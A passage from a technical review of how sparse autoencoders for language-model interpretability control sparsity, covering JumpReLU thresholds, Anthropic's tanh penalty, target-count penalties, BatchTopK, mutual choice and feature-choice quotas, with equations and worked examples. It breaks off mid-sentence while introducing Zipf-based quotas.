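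Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs, whose trained thresholds can be inspected. The SAEs cover every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B model. The researchers kept the loss and straight-through estimator from the original JumpReLU work, and said they chose JumpReLU over TopK partly because it lets the number of active latents vary by token. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) plots the thresholds for Gemma 2 2B, which seem to be higher in later layers.

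This rise could reflect rescaling rather than a stricter standard for what counts as active in later layers. Lieberum and colleagues scaled each layer's activations to a common size for training, then converted the trained SAEs back to the original scale. The original sizes differ between layers by orders of magnitude, so the converted thresholds differ too.

### The bandwidth and the shortage of signals

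The bandwidth $\varepsilon$ determines which tokens influence a threshold. A narrow window contains few tokens, so the gradient estimate is noisy, while a wide one biases the estimate by including tokens far from the threshold, where the benefit of the latent may differ. According to Lieberum and colleagues, an SAE trained with too large an $\varepsilon$ is sparse but reconstructs less accurately than it could, and if $\varepsilon$ is too small, the thresholds fail to train and the SAE never becomes sparse.

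Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose $\varepsilon = 0.001$ after a search, with activations scaled so that their mean squared length is one. This value worked across the models, layers and sites they tried. All latents share this bandwidth, however, and in an online discussion of the method Rajamanoharan noted that a fixed bandwidth can be too wide in some cases, but that adapting it during training would first require a reliable way to do so.

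These signals can be rare. Suppose a latent's pattern occurs on one token in 1,000, and its scores on those tokens are spread evenly over a range 0.5 wide. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, one in 500 of these scores falls in the window, so the pattern gives the threshold a signal roughly once per 500,000 tokens, or once every 122 batches at the original batch size of 4,096. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained each SAE on 8 billion tokens, which would give about 16,000 signals. False alarms near the threshold add more, but a rare latent's threshold still learns slowly.

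In the original recipe, the L0 penalty updates only the thresholds. The encoder and decoder learn only from the reconstruction loss, as in TopK. The penalty can therefore keep a latent from activating on unrelated tokens only by raising its threshold above their scores, not by changing the encoder row to lower those scores. Each threshold starts at 0.001, so nearly every positive score passes at first, and the SAE becomes sparse as the thresholds rise.

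Increasing $\lambda$ gradually may help keep latents alive. Rajamanoharan and colleagues raised it from zero over the first 10,000 steps, or about 41 million tokens, and few latents died even without resampling. They defined a dead latent as one that activates on fewer than one in 10 million tokens.

The slow start is a serious problem for people with less computing power. The practitioner's account *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports that the original recipe needs about 2 billion tokens, and that raising $\lambda$ seems to have no effect on the count for the first billion or so. The writer never got the recipe to work on a toy model. This is one person's experience, but it fits the calculation above and doesn't conflict with Google's results, since Google trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

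### Anthropic's changes to the penalty and the gradient

In its *Circuits Updates* of January 2025, Anthropic described a recipe that keeps the JumpReLU function but changes how the SAE learns to be sparse. Its penalty is

$$\lambda_S \sum_{i=1}^{m} \tanh\big(c\, f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2\big), \qquad c = 4$$

Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues had tried this levelling-off penalty in *Tanh Penalty in Dictionary Learning* to remedy shrinkage in ReLU SAEs. A contribution of length 1 already incurs 99.9% of the maximum penalty. The penalty is therefore almost the same for every latent that is more than weakly active, and it puts very little pressure on those activations to shrink.

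Unlike the original recipe, Anthropic's lets the gradient flow through the straight-through estimator to all parameters. The tanh penalty has a nonzero slope near zero, so it can also train the encoder to lower weak scores, and sparsity no longer depends on the thresholds alone.

Anthropic also uses a much wider window, with $\varepsilon = 2$. Its activation vectors have an average length of $\sqrt{n}$, so for vectors with 2,500 entries the window is 1/25 of the average length. Relative to the data, this is about 40 times as wide as the original window. Each threshold gets many more signals, but also more bias.

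The original mathematical justification does not carry over to this recipe. The chain rule uses the slope of the penalty at the latent's current value to estimate how much the penalty changes when the latent turns on. With a squared error, averaging the slopes just below and just above the threshold gives the correct change. The tanh penalty is steepest when the latent is off and nearly flat when it is on, so the average can be far from the true change. For a threshold of 2 and a decoder direction of length one, a narrow window with equal numbers of tokens on each side would overstate the increase about fourfold. The method may still train well, but $\lambda_S$ is no longer simply the penalty for one active latent.

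A second, much smaller penalty applies to inactive latents:

$$\lambda_P \sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{ReLU}\big(\theta_i - f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\, \|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$$

An inactive latent has a value of zero, so its penalty is proportional to its threshold, and training can reduce the penalty by lowering the threshold. A latent that never activates is penalized on every token, which gradually makes it easier to activate. Anthropic found this extremely helpful against dead latents. The penalty's coefficient is only $3 \times 10^{-6}$ because nearly all latents are inactive, and therefore penalized, on any given token.

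Anthropic also uses a different initialization, choosing the encoder biases so that about 10,000 latents are active on each input at first. It then raises $\lambda_S$ linearly over the whole run. This lets the number of active latents fall gradually while the latents are still being trained.

Anthropic says that it did not extensively test these choices one by one, so it is unclear which matters most. But the practitioner who struggled with the original recipe found that, with Anthropic's recipe, the count responded to the sparsity coefficient as readily as in an L1 SAE, without a huge number of training tokens. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that, in a toy model with a true mean count of 11, a wide range of coefficients gave SAEs with a mean L0 near 11. This behaviour is harder to check in a real language model, which has no known true count.

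### Aiming for a chosen count

Both recipes still need a sweep over the sparsity coefficient to reach a given mean L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues offer an alternative in which the penalty depends on the distance from a target count $T$:

$$\lambda \left(\frac{\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0}{T} - 1\right)^2$$

The same straight-through estimator can be used to train SAEs with this penalty. On Gemma 2 9B's residual stream after layer 20, training with $\lambda = 1$ produced SAEs with a mean L0 close to each target. They reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary JumpReLU SAEs with the same mean L0.

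For an SAE whose count is meant to vary, however, this formula has a drawback. It applies to a single token, so it penalises every token that departs from the target, in either direction. Suppose that the target is 50 and that half the tokens have 10 active latents and half have 90. The mean is exactly right, yet every token pays $0.64\lambda$. If all tokens had 50 active latents, none would pay anything. Writing $k$ for a token's count and $\bar{k}$ for the mean count, the average penalty without the factor $\lambda$ is

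$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{k}{T} - 1\right)^2\right] = \left(\frac{\bar{k}}{T} - 1\right)^2 + \frac{\text{Var}(k)}{T^2}$$

The first term keeps the mean on target. The second penalises variation between tokens, which makes the SAE behave more like TopK.

The pull toward a uniform count may be weak in practice, because each latent has the same threshold on every token. The SAE can only even out the counts by raising the thresholds of latents that tend to fire on tokens with many active latents and lowering the thresholds of those that tend to fire on tokens with few. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the two penalties by mean L0 and reconstruction quality, which don't show whether the counts became more uniform. Averaging the count over a batch before squaring the difference would remove most of the problem, because the penalty would then apply to the batch mean instead of to each token.

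Target penalties have since become common in JumpReLU work. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) used one to train SAEs on medical text, with the original bandwidth of 0.001, a coefficient of 1 and a limit on the size of each gradient step to keep training stable. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, adopted a similar penalty for a suite covering Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters:

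$$\lambda\, \frac{2}{T}\, \big(\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0 - T\big)^2$$

The paper also writes this one as a penalty on each token. By this formula, one more active latent adds about $\lambda$ to the penalty on a token with a quarter more active latents than the target, and about $4\lambda$ on a token with twice the target. On a token below the target, adding a latent lowers the penalty even if it doesn't improve the reconstruction.

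McDougall and colleagues kept the bandwidth at 0.001 but lengthened the warm-up of $\lambda$ from 10,000 steps to 50,000. They built their models that cover several layers at once from SAEs already trained on single layers. The combined model began with far more active latents than they wanted, so they set a high target at first and lowered it over 50,000 steps.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a suite of sparse autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen3 chat models, released in June 2026 by a team led by Alibaba. The suite covers three sites in every layer of the 1.7-billion- and 4-billion-parameter models, and part of the 8-billion-parameter model. The settings are again a bandwidth of 0.001 and a coefficient of 1, with targets of 80 and 160 active latents. The paper gives the L0 loss without a target, so the exact form of the target term is unclear.

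Doubling the target had little effect on the fraction of variance explained in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but it generally helped the model predict text from the reconstructions. The additional latents therefore seem to carry information that matters more for the model's predictions than for the variance explained.

### Gated SAEs and the 2024 evaluation

Gated SAEs, the immediate predecessor of JumpReLU SAEs, separate selection from size by computing two scores for each latent. The gate score decides whether the latent is on, and the magnitude score gives its value:

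$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = H\big(\pi_i^{\text{gate}}(\mathbf{x})\big) \cdot \text{ReLU}\big(\pi_i^{\text{mag}}(\mathbf{x})\big)$$

To save parameters, the two encoders share their weights. Each magnitude row is the gate row multiplied by a positive number $r_i$, with a separate bias. This means that

$$\pi_i^{\text{mag}} = r_i\,\big(\pi_i^{\text{gate}} - b_i^{\text{gate}}\big) + b_i^{\text{mag}}$$

The gate is open when $\pi_i^{\text{gate}}$ is above zero, or equivalently when $\pi_i^{\text{mag}}$ is above $b_i^{\text{mag}} - r_i b_i^{\text{gate}}$. If this value is positive, the latent is a JumpReLU with this value as its threshold. If it is negative, the ReLU sets the threshold to zero.

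Gated and JumpReLU SAEs differ in how they are trained. The gate's step function has no gradient, so the original Gated loss puts an L1 penalty on the positive gate scores and adds an auxiliary loss that trains those scores to reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder. The penalty can shrink the gate scores without shrinking the final values, but the choice of latents still depends on a penalty on the scores' size, and training needs a second reconstruction. JumpReLU replaces both terms with a direct penalty on the number of active latents.

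Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. Each SAE had about 131,000 latents. The activations came from the residual stream, attention outputs and feed-forward (MLP) outputs after layers 9, 20 and 31. They mainly measured how much the language model's prediction loss rose when the reconstruction replaced the original activation. At equal mean L0, JumpReLU consistently beat Gated SAEs and matched or slightly beat TopK. At layer 20, the original Gated recipe left about 40% of latents dead despite resampling.

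Five human raters judged 405 latents from 81 SAEs and found the latents of all three types about equally interpretable. In an automated test, Gemini Flash explained each latent and then predicted its activations from the explanation. The average scores of the three types differed far less than the scores of latents within a type.

This evaluation supports JumpReLU as a method more strongly than it supports letting the count vary. Gated SAEs also let the count vary but reconstructed less accurately than JumpReLU SAEs, while TopK SAEs, which fix the count, matched or nearly matched JumpReLU. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs also use different training losses, so even JumpReLU's small advantage may not come from the variable count. However, the evaluation excluded start-of-text and other special tokens, so JumpReLU could not benefit from using fewer latents on these tokens, the easiest case.

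Rajamanoharan and colleagues called JumpReLU a "mild improvement". They also noted that it is more efficient to train, because it needs neither an auxiliary loss nor the partial sorting that TopK requires. Their published results covered only one language model, though preliminary tests on the Pythia models were consistent with them.

### Dense latents

The same evaluation found that JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more dense latents, meaning latents active on more than 10% of tokens, than Gated SAEs did, though these were still a tiny share of the dictionary. JumpReLU had about as many as TopK or fewer. When the cutoff was 1% of tokens, the difference from Gated SAEs disappeared or reversed.

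The L0 penalty is relatively light on dense latents. A latent with a value of 5 on every token adds $\lambda$ per token to the loss, whereas under an L1 penalty it would add $5\lambda$. Anthropic had already observed that methods that reduce shrinkage often produce dense latents. It considered them a problem when the number of active latents was high, but found that at low numbers, which these methods make practical, the latents were at least as good as those of standard SAEs.

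Dense latents are often hard to interpret. In a Google DeepMind progress update of March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues argued that the average interpretability of randomly chosen latents is misleading, because a few uninterpretable latents barely change it even if they are always active. Such latents may still make up a noticeable part of the active set on a typical token. For example, 20 dense latents that are each active on half of all tokens add 10 to the mean L0.

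One response is to penalise how often each latent is active. This frequency is the average of the latent's step function over a batch, so the straight-through estimator can also supply its gradient. McDougall and colleagues added such a penalty to their target-count loss, and a strong version eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. They also found that rarer latents tended to be somewhat more interpretable.

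Whether this improves the dictionary depends on what the dense latents represent. A reader of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the Google DeepMind update that proposed a new penalty, objected in a comment that these latents might describe parts of the model's activations that really are dense. If so, splitting them into rarer latents could raise interpretability scores while making the SAE a worse description of the model.

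Experiments in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* support this objection. The paper takes an SAE trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removes the directions of its dense latents from the activations, and trains a new SAE on what is left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. If dense latents were just a by-product of training, the new SAE should have learned them again. The experiment used TopK SAEs, partly because they train reliably, so it did not test JumpReLU directly.

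They then examined the dense latents in Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs and found recognisable roles for many of them. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text. Others affect how uncertain the model's next prediction is, or promote words that begin with a certain letter. In both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, the densest latents mostly come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's value can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative.

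Suppose a model stores a quantity along one line in every activation vector. An SAE can represent it with two opposite latents, one of which is active on each token. If a frequency limit prevents any latent from being active on more than 10% of tokens, the SAE needs at least ten latents to represent the quantity on every token, or it must leave the quantity out of some reconstructions. The number of active latents per token would stay about the same, but a person reading the dictionary would find ten or more narrow patterns instead of a single quantity.

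## Mutual choice and BatchTopK: one budget shared by all tokens in a batch

JumpReLU training applies a fixed penalty for each active latent, and the mean L0 depends on the size of that penalty. With mutual choice and BatchTopK, the experimenter instead fixes the total number of activations in a batch, so activations used by one token leave fewer for the others.

### Sparsity as an allocation problem

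Ayonrinde treats sparsity as the allocation of a scarce resource. Take a batch of $B$ tokens and an SAE with $F$ latents, where $F$ is the dictionary size that earlier formulas called $m$. A token and a latent are matched when the latent is active on that token, so there are $BF$ possible matches. The budget allows at most $M$ of them, a tiny share of the total. The problem is to choose the ones that give the lowest reconstruction error. Ayonrinde compares this to a university that can award at most $M$ degrees, where a student may take several subjects and a subject may admit many students.

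The pre-activations form a table $\mathbf{Z}'$ with one row per token and one column per latent. A second table $\mathbf{S}$ of the same shape marks the chosen matches with ones and has zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry gives the latent values that go to the decoder.

TopK solves this problem with the extra constraint that every row of $\mathbf{S}$ contains exactly $k$ ones. The budget is then $M = kB$, or 131,072 matches for a batch of 4,096 tokens with $k = 32$. Mutual choice keeps this budget but drops the constraint on rows.

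The pre-activations alone don't determine the best choice, because the directions of latents overlap and the value of one match depends on the others. Ayonrinde therefore adds the monotonic importance heuristic, the assumption that larger pre-activations are likely to matter more for reconstruction. With it, the problem becomes easy:

$$\max_{\mathbf{S}} \sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\, Z'_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i,j} S_{ij} \le M$$

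The solution is the mutual choice rule, which keeps the $M$ largest entries of the whole table, whichever tokens and latents they belong to.

### Do larger scores matter more?

Ayonrinde gives an informal argument for the heuristic, which we can make exact. Suppose a latent has value $v$ and a decoder direction $\mathbf{d}$ of length one, and let $\mathbf{e}$ be the reconstruction error while the latent is on. Switching it off changes the squared error by

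$$v^2 + 2v\,(\mathbf{e} \cdot \mathbf{d})$$

This can't exceed $v^2 + 2v\|\mathbf{e}\|_2$, so a latent with a small value can only make a small difference. Ayonrinde adds that active latents should rarely cancel one another when they are far fewer than the entries in the activation vector.

However, a latent with a large value may have little effect on the error. Suppose a latent has a value of 3, but other active latents point in similar directions, so the reconstruction overshoots by 1.5 along $\mathbf{d}$. Then $\mathbf{e} \cdot \mathbf{d} = -1.5$, and switching the latent off changes the squared error by $9 - 9 = 0$. Switching off an isolated latent with a value of 1 adds 1 to the squared error, but the rule would drop that latent first because its value is smaller.

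Ayonrinde lists the heuristic among the method's limitations. A small activation may be critical in a particular context, for the reconstruction or for the language model's predictions, but the rule can't take this into account. Latents may also have different natural scales, so a score of 0.6 could be strong for one latent and noise for another. Mutual choice compares every score with every other, while JumpReLU avoids comparisons across latents by giving each latent its own threshold.

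Gated SAEs provide some indirect evidence. Gated SAEs whose two encoders share weights tie selection to the size of a score, and they tend to perform better than those with fully separate encoders. Ayonrinde points out that this could mean the heuristic is roughly true, or that it is a helpful shortcut for small SAEs but larger ones would do better to learn without it.

Unlike TopK, mutual choice compares scores across tokens, so the length of a token's activation vector affects how many latents it gets, as with L1 and JumpReLU. If token C's vector in the running example were a tenth as long, its three best scores would be 0.25, 0.18 and 0.15. In a batch with tokens A and B and a budget of six, C would get one latent instead of three. Ayonrinde scales every input vector to length one, which removes this effect.

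### BatchTopK and the running example

Bussmann and colleagues developed almost the same rule at the same time and called it BatchTopK. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines it through the set $\mathcal{I}$ of the $Bk$ token–latent pairs with the highest total score. In the notation used here, the value of latent $j$ on token $b$ is

$$f_j(\mathbf{x}_b) = \begin{cases} \pi_j(\mathbf{x}_b) & \text{if } (b, j) \in \mathcal{I} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

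The main difference from mutual choice is in training, where Ayonrinde adds a further loss to keep rarely active latents in use.

For tokens A, B and C, a budget of $M = 6$ gives the same mean L0 as TopK with $k = 2$. The six largest of the 18 scores are 5.0, 3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 1.8 and 1.5.

| Token | Values kept | Active count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 1 |
| B | 3.0, 2.0 | 2 |
| C | 2.5, 1.8, 1.5 | 3 |

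Compared with TopK, the rule moves one place from A to C, which lowers the total squared error from 3.16 to 1.00 under the earlier assumptions.

Lubana and colleagues explain the difference between the rules with Lagrange multipliers. Here, a multiplier measures roughly how much the reconstruction would improve if the budget allowed one more active latent. TopK has a separate budget for each token, and so a separate multiplier for each. An extra latent would help little on token A and a lot on token C, but TopK can't move one from A to C. BatchTopK has one multiplier for all tokens in the batch, just as JumpReLU has one $\lambda$. JumpReLU keeps $\lambda$ fixed and lets the number of active latents vary, whereas BatchTopK fixes the total number for the batch and lets the multiplier vary from batch to batch.

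A low count doesn't always mean a simple token, though, because the rule keeps the largest scores in the batch and a complex token may have only weak ones. Suppose a batch with a budget of eight contains A, B, C and a fourth token with ten patterns, each scoring 0.5. The seven largest scores all belong to A, B and C, so the fourth token gets only one latent, the same number as A, even though it is more complex than any of them.

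### How the count depends on the batch

The number of active latents for a token also depends on the other tokens in its batch. In a batch of three copies of A, BatchTopK still keeps six scores, three of 5.0 and three of 0.3, so each copy has two active latents, as under TopK. In a batch of three copies of C, each copy keeps 2.5 and 1.8 but loses the 1.5 that C kept when batched with A and B. For a batch of one token, BatchTopK is identical to TopK.

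Large, well-mixed batches make this effect small. Suppose the count per token had a standard deviation of 20 under a fixed cut-off. The mean over 4,096 independent tokens would then have a standard deviation of $20/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.3, so the cut-off would hardly need to move between batches. Ayonrinde shuffles the activations before training, which makes the tokens in each batch closer to independent.

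The remaining variation may even help an SAE work at values of $k$ other than the one used in training. Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs overfit to the training value. Ayonrinde reports that mutual choice SAEs, in which the same token can have a different number of active latents in different batches, reconstruct well over a wider range of $k$.

### Replacing the batch with a threshold

After training, a researcher usually wants a token's latents to depend on that token alone. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the batch rule with a single threshold for all latents. They take the smallest positive value that survives in each of a number of batches and average these minima:

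$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{X}}\big[\min\{f_j(\mathbf{x}_b) : f_j(\mathbf{x}_b) > 0\}\big]$$

Here $\mathbf{X}$ is a batch. The result is a JumpReLU SAE in which every latent has the same threshold. Ayonrinde suggests a similar replacement for single tokens or single texts.

In the example, the smallest surviving value is 1.5 for the mixed batch, 0.3 for three copies of A and 1.8 for three copies of C. Averaging these gives $\theta = 1.2$. With this threshold, token A always has one active latent and C always has three, regardless of the other tokens in the batch. But the mean L0 is no longer fixed at 2. It would be 1 for a text made up of tokens like A and 3 for one made up of tokens like C.

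Real SAEs miss their targets by less. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, trained BatchTopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and a budget of 20 per token. The mean L0 was 19.0 on Pythia-160M and 19.7 on Gemma 2 2B. Exact batch selection would have given 20, so the threshold probably caused the shortfall. Their own design, whose latents carry part of their value from one token to the next, overshot the target, with means of 22.3 and 22.6. It was trained on continuous sequences of 256 tokens instead of shuffled tokens, which may have made the cut-off vary more between batches.

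These gaps are small, but they matter for comparisons at equal sparsity. A fair test should use the mean L0 measured with the threshold in place, not the $k$ from training.

### Setting the count directly

With BatchTopK, an experimenter who wants a mean L0 of 50 sets $k = 50$ and trains once, though the threshold can introduce some error in the mean. The target can be fractional, because only the total number of active latents in the batch must be a whole number. *Sparse but Wrong* tests a fractional target in a toy model with five patterns, where an average of two are present at a time. A BatchTopK SAE with a mean L0 of 2 recovered the patterns, but with a mean of 1.8 the latents mixed correlated patterns together, even though training started from the correct solution.

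So a shared budget can also give a token a poor number of latents. In a larger toy model with a true mean of 11 active features, SAEs whose budget fell from 20 to 11 during training still learned the correct patterns, while those whose budget rose from 2 to 11 kept many incorrect latents. This favours starting with a large budget and reducing it.

### Shrinkage and dead latents

Mutual choice and BatchTopK do not penalise the size of a latent's value, so both avoid the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. Gao and colleagues make the same argument for TopK.

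Training needs no straight-through estimator either, but latents can still die. A latent gets a gradient from the main loss only on tokens where it is active. In the mixed batch, latent 4 is active on C, where TopK had dropped it, but latents 5 and 6 are off on all three tokens. A shared budget may be worse for weak latents than TopK in one respect, because TopK's spare place on A gives a gradient to a latent with a score of only 0.3.

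Bussmann and colleagues use the same remedy as Gao and colleagues, an auxiliary loss known as aux_k. It takes the error $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ left by the active latents and tries to reconstruct it from the dead latents with the highest scores, usually 512 of them. If $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ is that reconstruction, the full loss is

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|\mathbf{e} - \hat{\mathbf{e}}\|_2^2$$

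with $\alpha$ usually 1/32. The second term gives dead latents a gradient that pulls them toward whatever the SAE currently misses. Luo and colleagues used the same weight, and 91% of latents on Pythia-160M and 92% on Gemma 2 2B were active at least once in evaluation.

Ayonrinde argues that aux_k acts too late, because it applies only after a latent has died. A rarely active latent gets few updates, so it stays less useful than its competitors and becomes active even less often. Ayonrinde calls a latent "dying" if it is among the 25% of latents that are active least often and is active less than 60% as often as a Zipf curve, fitted to the frequencies of all latents, predicts for its rank. For example, if the curve predicts 10 activations per 100,000 tokens, a latent in the bottom quarter counts as dying when it has fewer than 6.

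The aux_zipf loss has the same form as aux_k but builds $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ from dying latents. It is meant to keep these latents from becoming dead and to help recently revived ones recover. Ayonrinde trained mutual choice SAEs with both losses and found fewer dead latents with aux_zipf than without it.

Resampling dead latents is an alternative to an auxiliary loss. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), which applies BatchTopK to a network that generates molecules, uses squared error alone and resamples dead latents every 10 passes through the data, replacing at most 2% each time. That SAE has only 1,024 latents, so its success is weak evidence that the same approach would work for dictionaries with millions.

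### Experiments on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B

Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK with TopK and JumpReLU on the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layer 8 and of Gemma 2 2B at layer 12. They trained each SAE on 1 billion tokens of web text in batches of 4,096. The dictionaries had between 3,072 and 24,576 latents for GPT-2 and 16,384 for Gemma. The TopK and BatchTopK SAEs used a $k$ of 16, 32 or 64. For JumpReLU, the researchers chose three sparsity coefficients per model to bring the mean L0 close to those values.

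| BatchTopK compared with | Measure | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Squared error | Mostly better | Better |
| TopK | Rise in prediction loss | Mostly better | Better |
| JumpReLU | Squared error | Better at every $k$ | Better at every $k$ |
| JumpReLU | Rise in prediction loss | Better at every $k$ | Better only at $k = 16$ |

The comparison between BatchTopK and TopK is the closest so far to a direct test of letting the number of active latents vary by token. The two SAEs use the same loss, auxiliary loss and training set-up, and differ only in whether the budget applies to each token or to the whole batch. The start-of-text token can't account for much of BatchTopK's advantage, since it frees only about a quarter of a latent for each other token. The gain probably arises during training, because Gao and colleagues found that applying a single threshold to an already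 trained TopK SAE did not improve it.

The comparison with JumpReLU is harder to interpret. On Gemma, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately but did less harm to the model's predictions at higher counts of active latents, so the components they kept mattered more to the model. JumpReLU may also have been at a disadvantage, because Bussmann and colleagues used the original narrow bandwidth of 0.001, which makes its thresholds learn slowly, and only 1 billion tokens, an eighth of what Google used in its own evaluation.

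Bussmann and colleagues did not test interpretability. They expected BatchTopK latents to be about as interpretable as TopK latents because the designs are so similar.

In both groups' SAEs, the number of active latents varies widely across tokens, which confirms that BatchTopK and mutual choice divide the shared budget unevenly. But the mutual choice SAE still activated about 10 latents on the start-of-text token, where one should be enough. The rule keeps every score above the batch's cut-off and does nothing to favor one latent over ten.

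### One cut-off for every latent

Two later papers test BatchTopK's comparison of scores across latents. In *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that BatchTopK creates an "activation lottery", in which latents with rare but very high scores crowd out latents that activate more often with moderate scores. They instead score each latent over the whole batch, keep only the highest-scoring latents, and apply BatchTopK to those.

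On layer 6 of Pythia-160M, BatchTopK explained 97.5% of the variance, compared with 95.3% for a version that scores latents by the length of their column in the batch table. In four tests of how well a few latents predict known properties of text, the column-length version was clearly ahead in two (74% against 68% accuracy, and 85% against 80%), level in one and behind in one. BatchTopK had the highest automated interpretability score and learned more consistent latents across random seeds.

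These results don't establish that a lottery is the cause. A latent with a score of 100 on 5% of tokens has a longer column than one with a score of 10 on half of all tokens, with a root-mean-square score of 22.4 against 7.1. Column length therefore favours the rare latent, not the common one as Oozeer and colleagues say, so this pool would not screen the rare latent out. The experiments also covered only one layer of one model, with only 25 million training tokens.

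*Sparse but Wrong* gives better evidence of a problem related to Ayonrinde's concern about natural scales. In tests on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B where a few latents had to predict properties of text, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs performed similarly at low L0, but JumpReLU did much better at high L0. In a BatchTopK SAE with a mean L0 of 750, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others mixed several patterns. The paper suggests this happens because a single cut-off can be too low for some latents and too high for others.

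Latent 5 in the running example shows why training can't easily repair this. With the shared threshold of 1.2, the SAE drops latent 5's score of 0.6 on token C, which adds 0.36 to the squared error. Raising the latent's bias by 0.6 would bring the score up to the threshold, but the value would then be 0.6 too large, which would add the same 0.36.

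## Feature choice: each latent picks its tokens

Using a single cut-off requires comparing scores from different latents, which may have different natural scales. Ayonrinde's second design, feature choice, avoids this comparison by giving each latent its own share of the budget. A token can then have any number of active latents, including none.

Latent $i$ has a quota of $m_i$ tokens per batch and keeps its $m_i$ highest scores:

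$$f_i(\mathbf{x}_b) = \begin{cases} \pi_i(\mathbf{x}_b) & \text{if token } b \text{ is among the } m_i \text{ tokens with the highest } \pi_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The quotas add up to the budget $M$. In the token–latent table, feature choice fixes how many scores it keeps in each latent's column, whereas TopK fixes how many it keeps in each token's row.

The simplest version gives every latent the same quota, $M/F$, where $F$ is the number of latents. If tokens A, B and C share a budget of six and there are six latents, each latent has a quota of one.

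| Token | Values under feature choice, quota 1 | Active count | Values under mutual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 1 | 5.0 |
| B | 3.0, 2.0 | 2 | 3.0, 2.0 |
| C | 1.5, 0.6, 0.4 | 3 | 2.5, 1.8, 1.5 |

Each token gets as many latents as under mutual choice, but token C loses its two strongest scores. Latents 2 and 3 fill their quotas with token B, where they score higher. Token C gets 0.6 from latent 5 and 0.4 from latent 6 instead, because those latents score even lower on A and B. Under the same assumptions as before, the total squared error is 9.97, compared with 1.00 for mutual choice and 3.16 for TopK. The error is this high even though every token gets a sensible number of latents, because C's two lost scores account for 9.49 of it.

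The score of 0.6 could be worth keeping if latent 5's scores are typically small. The score of 0.4 is more likely to be noise, but feature choice keeps it to fill latent 6's quota of tokens.

Quotas of 1, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0 would reproduce the mutual choice result exactly, so most of the loss comes from making the quotas equal. In this example, the kept scores sum to 12.5 under feature choice with equal quotas and 15.8 under mutual choice. No quotas can beat mutual choice on this sum, which is Ayonrinde's objective, because feature choice solves the same problem with an added constraint. If feature choice has an advantage, it must come from scores that aren't comparable across latents, or from the quotas' effect on training.

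### Earlier uses of the rule

Ayonrinde takes the idea from mixture-of-experts models. These language models replace some layers with many parallel networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Usually each token goes to its highest-scoring experts, just as TopK picks latents. *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing* (Zhou, Lei and colleagues, 2022) instead has each expert pick its highest-scoring tokens. For a batch of $n$ tokens and $e$ experts, each expert takes $nc/e$ tokens, where $c$ is the average number of experts per token. With 1,024 tokens, 64 experts and $c = 2$, each expert takes 32 tokens.

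Zhou and colleagues wanted to balance the load across experts. When tokens choose their experts, popular experts can receive 20% to 40% more tokens than they have room for, so some go unprocessed, while unpopular experts get little training. Zhou and colleagues' method reached the same prediction quality as a standard two-experts-per-token router in fewer than half the training steps. Each step also took 20% longer with the standard router, because the step had to wait for the busiest expert.

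An SAE doesn't have this last problem. Its encoder computes every latent's score on every token anyway, so equal quotas save no time, and the reason to use them is to keep latents in training. Skipping a token also has a different effect in an SAE. Suppose the batch contains a fourth token whose scores are all 90% of token C's. No latent picks it, so the SAE reconstructs it as the decoder bias alone. Scaling all inputs to length one rules out this exact case, but not a token that comes a close second for many latents. Zhou and colleagues alternate expert layers with ordinary ones, which they think softens the effect of skipping tokens, but an SAE has no ordinary layers.

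Makhzani and Frey (2014) had already used the uniform version of the rule in *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*. They kept a fixed percentage of each hidden unit's highest activations in each batch, and called this "lifetime sparsity". Every unit then gets an update from every batch, which was meant to prevent dead units. On images of handwritten digits, a simple classifier made 1.20% errors using the features from their autoencoder and 1.35% using those from a fixed-count design like TopK. However, they switched off the quota when extracting the features, so the result supports using it to train a dictionary but doesn't test using it to choose a few latents per token. They also found that a quota could be too strict, giving features that matched whole images instead of their parts.

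### Zipf quotas

Equal quotas assume that every pattern is equally common. To find more realistic ones, Ayonrinde counted how often each latent was active in the open SAEs that Gao and colleagues had released, ranked the latents from most to least common, and fitted a Zipf curve:

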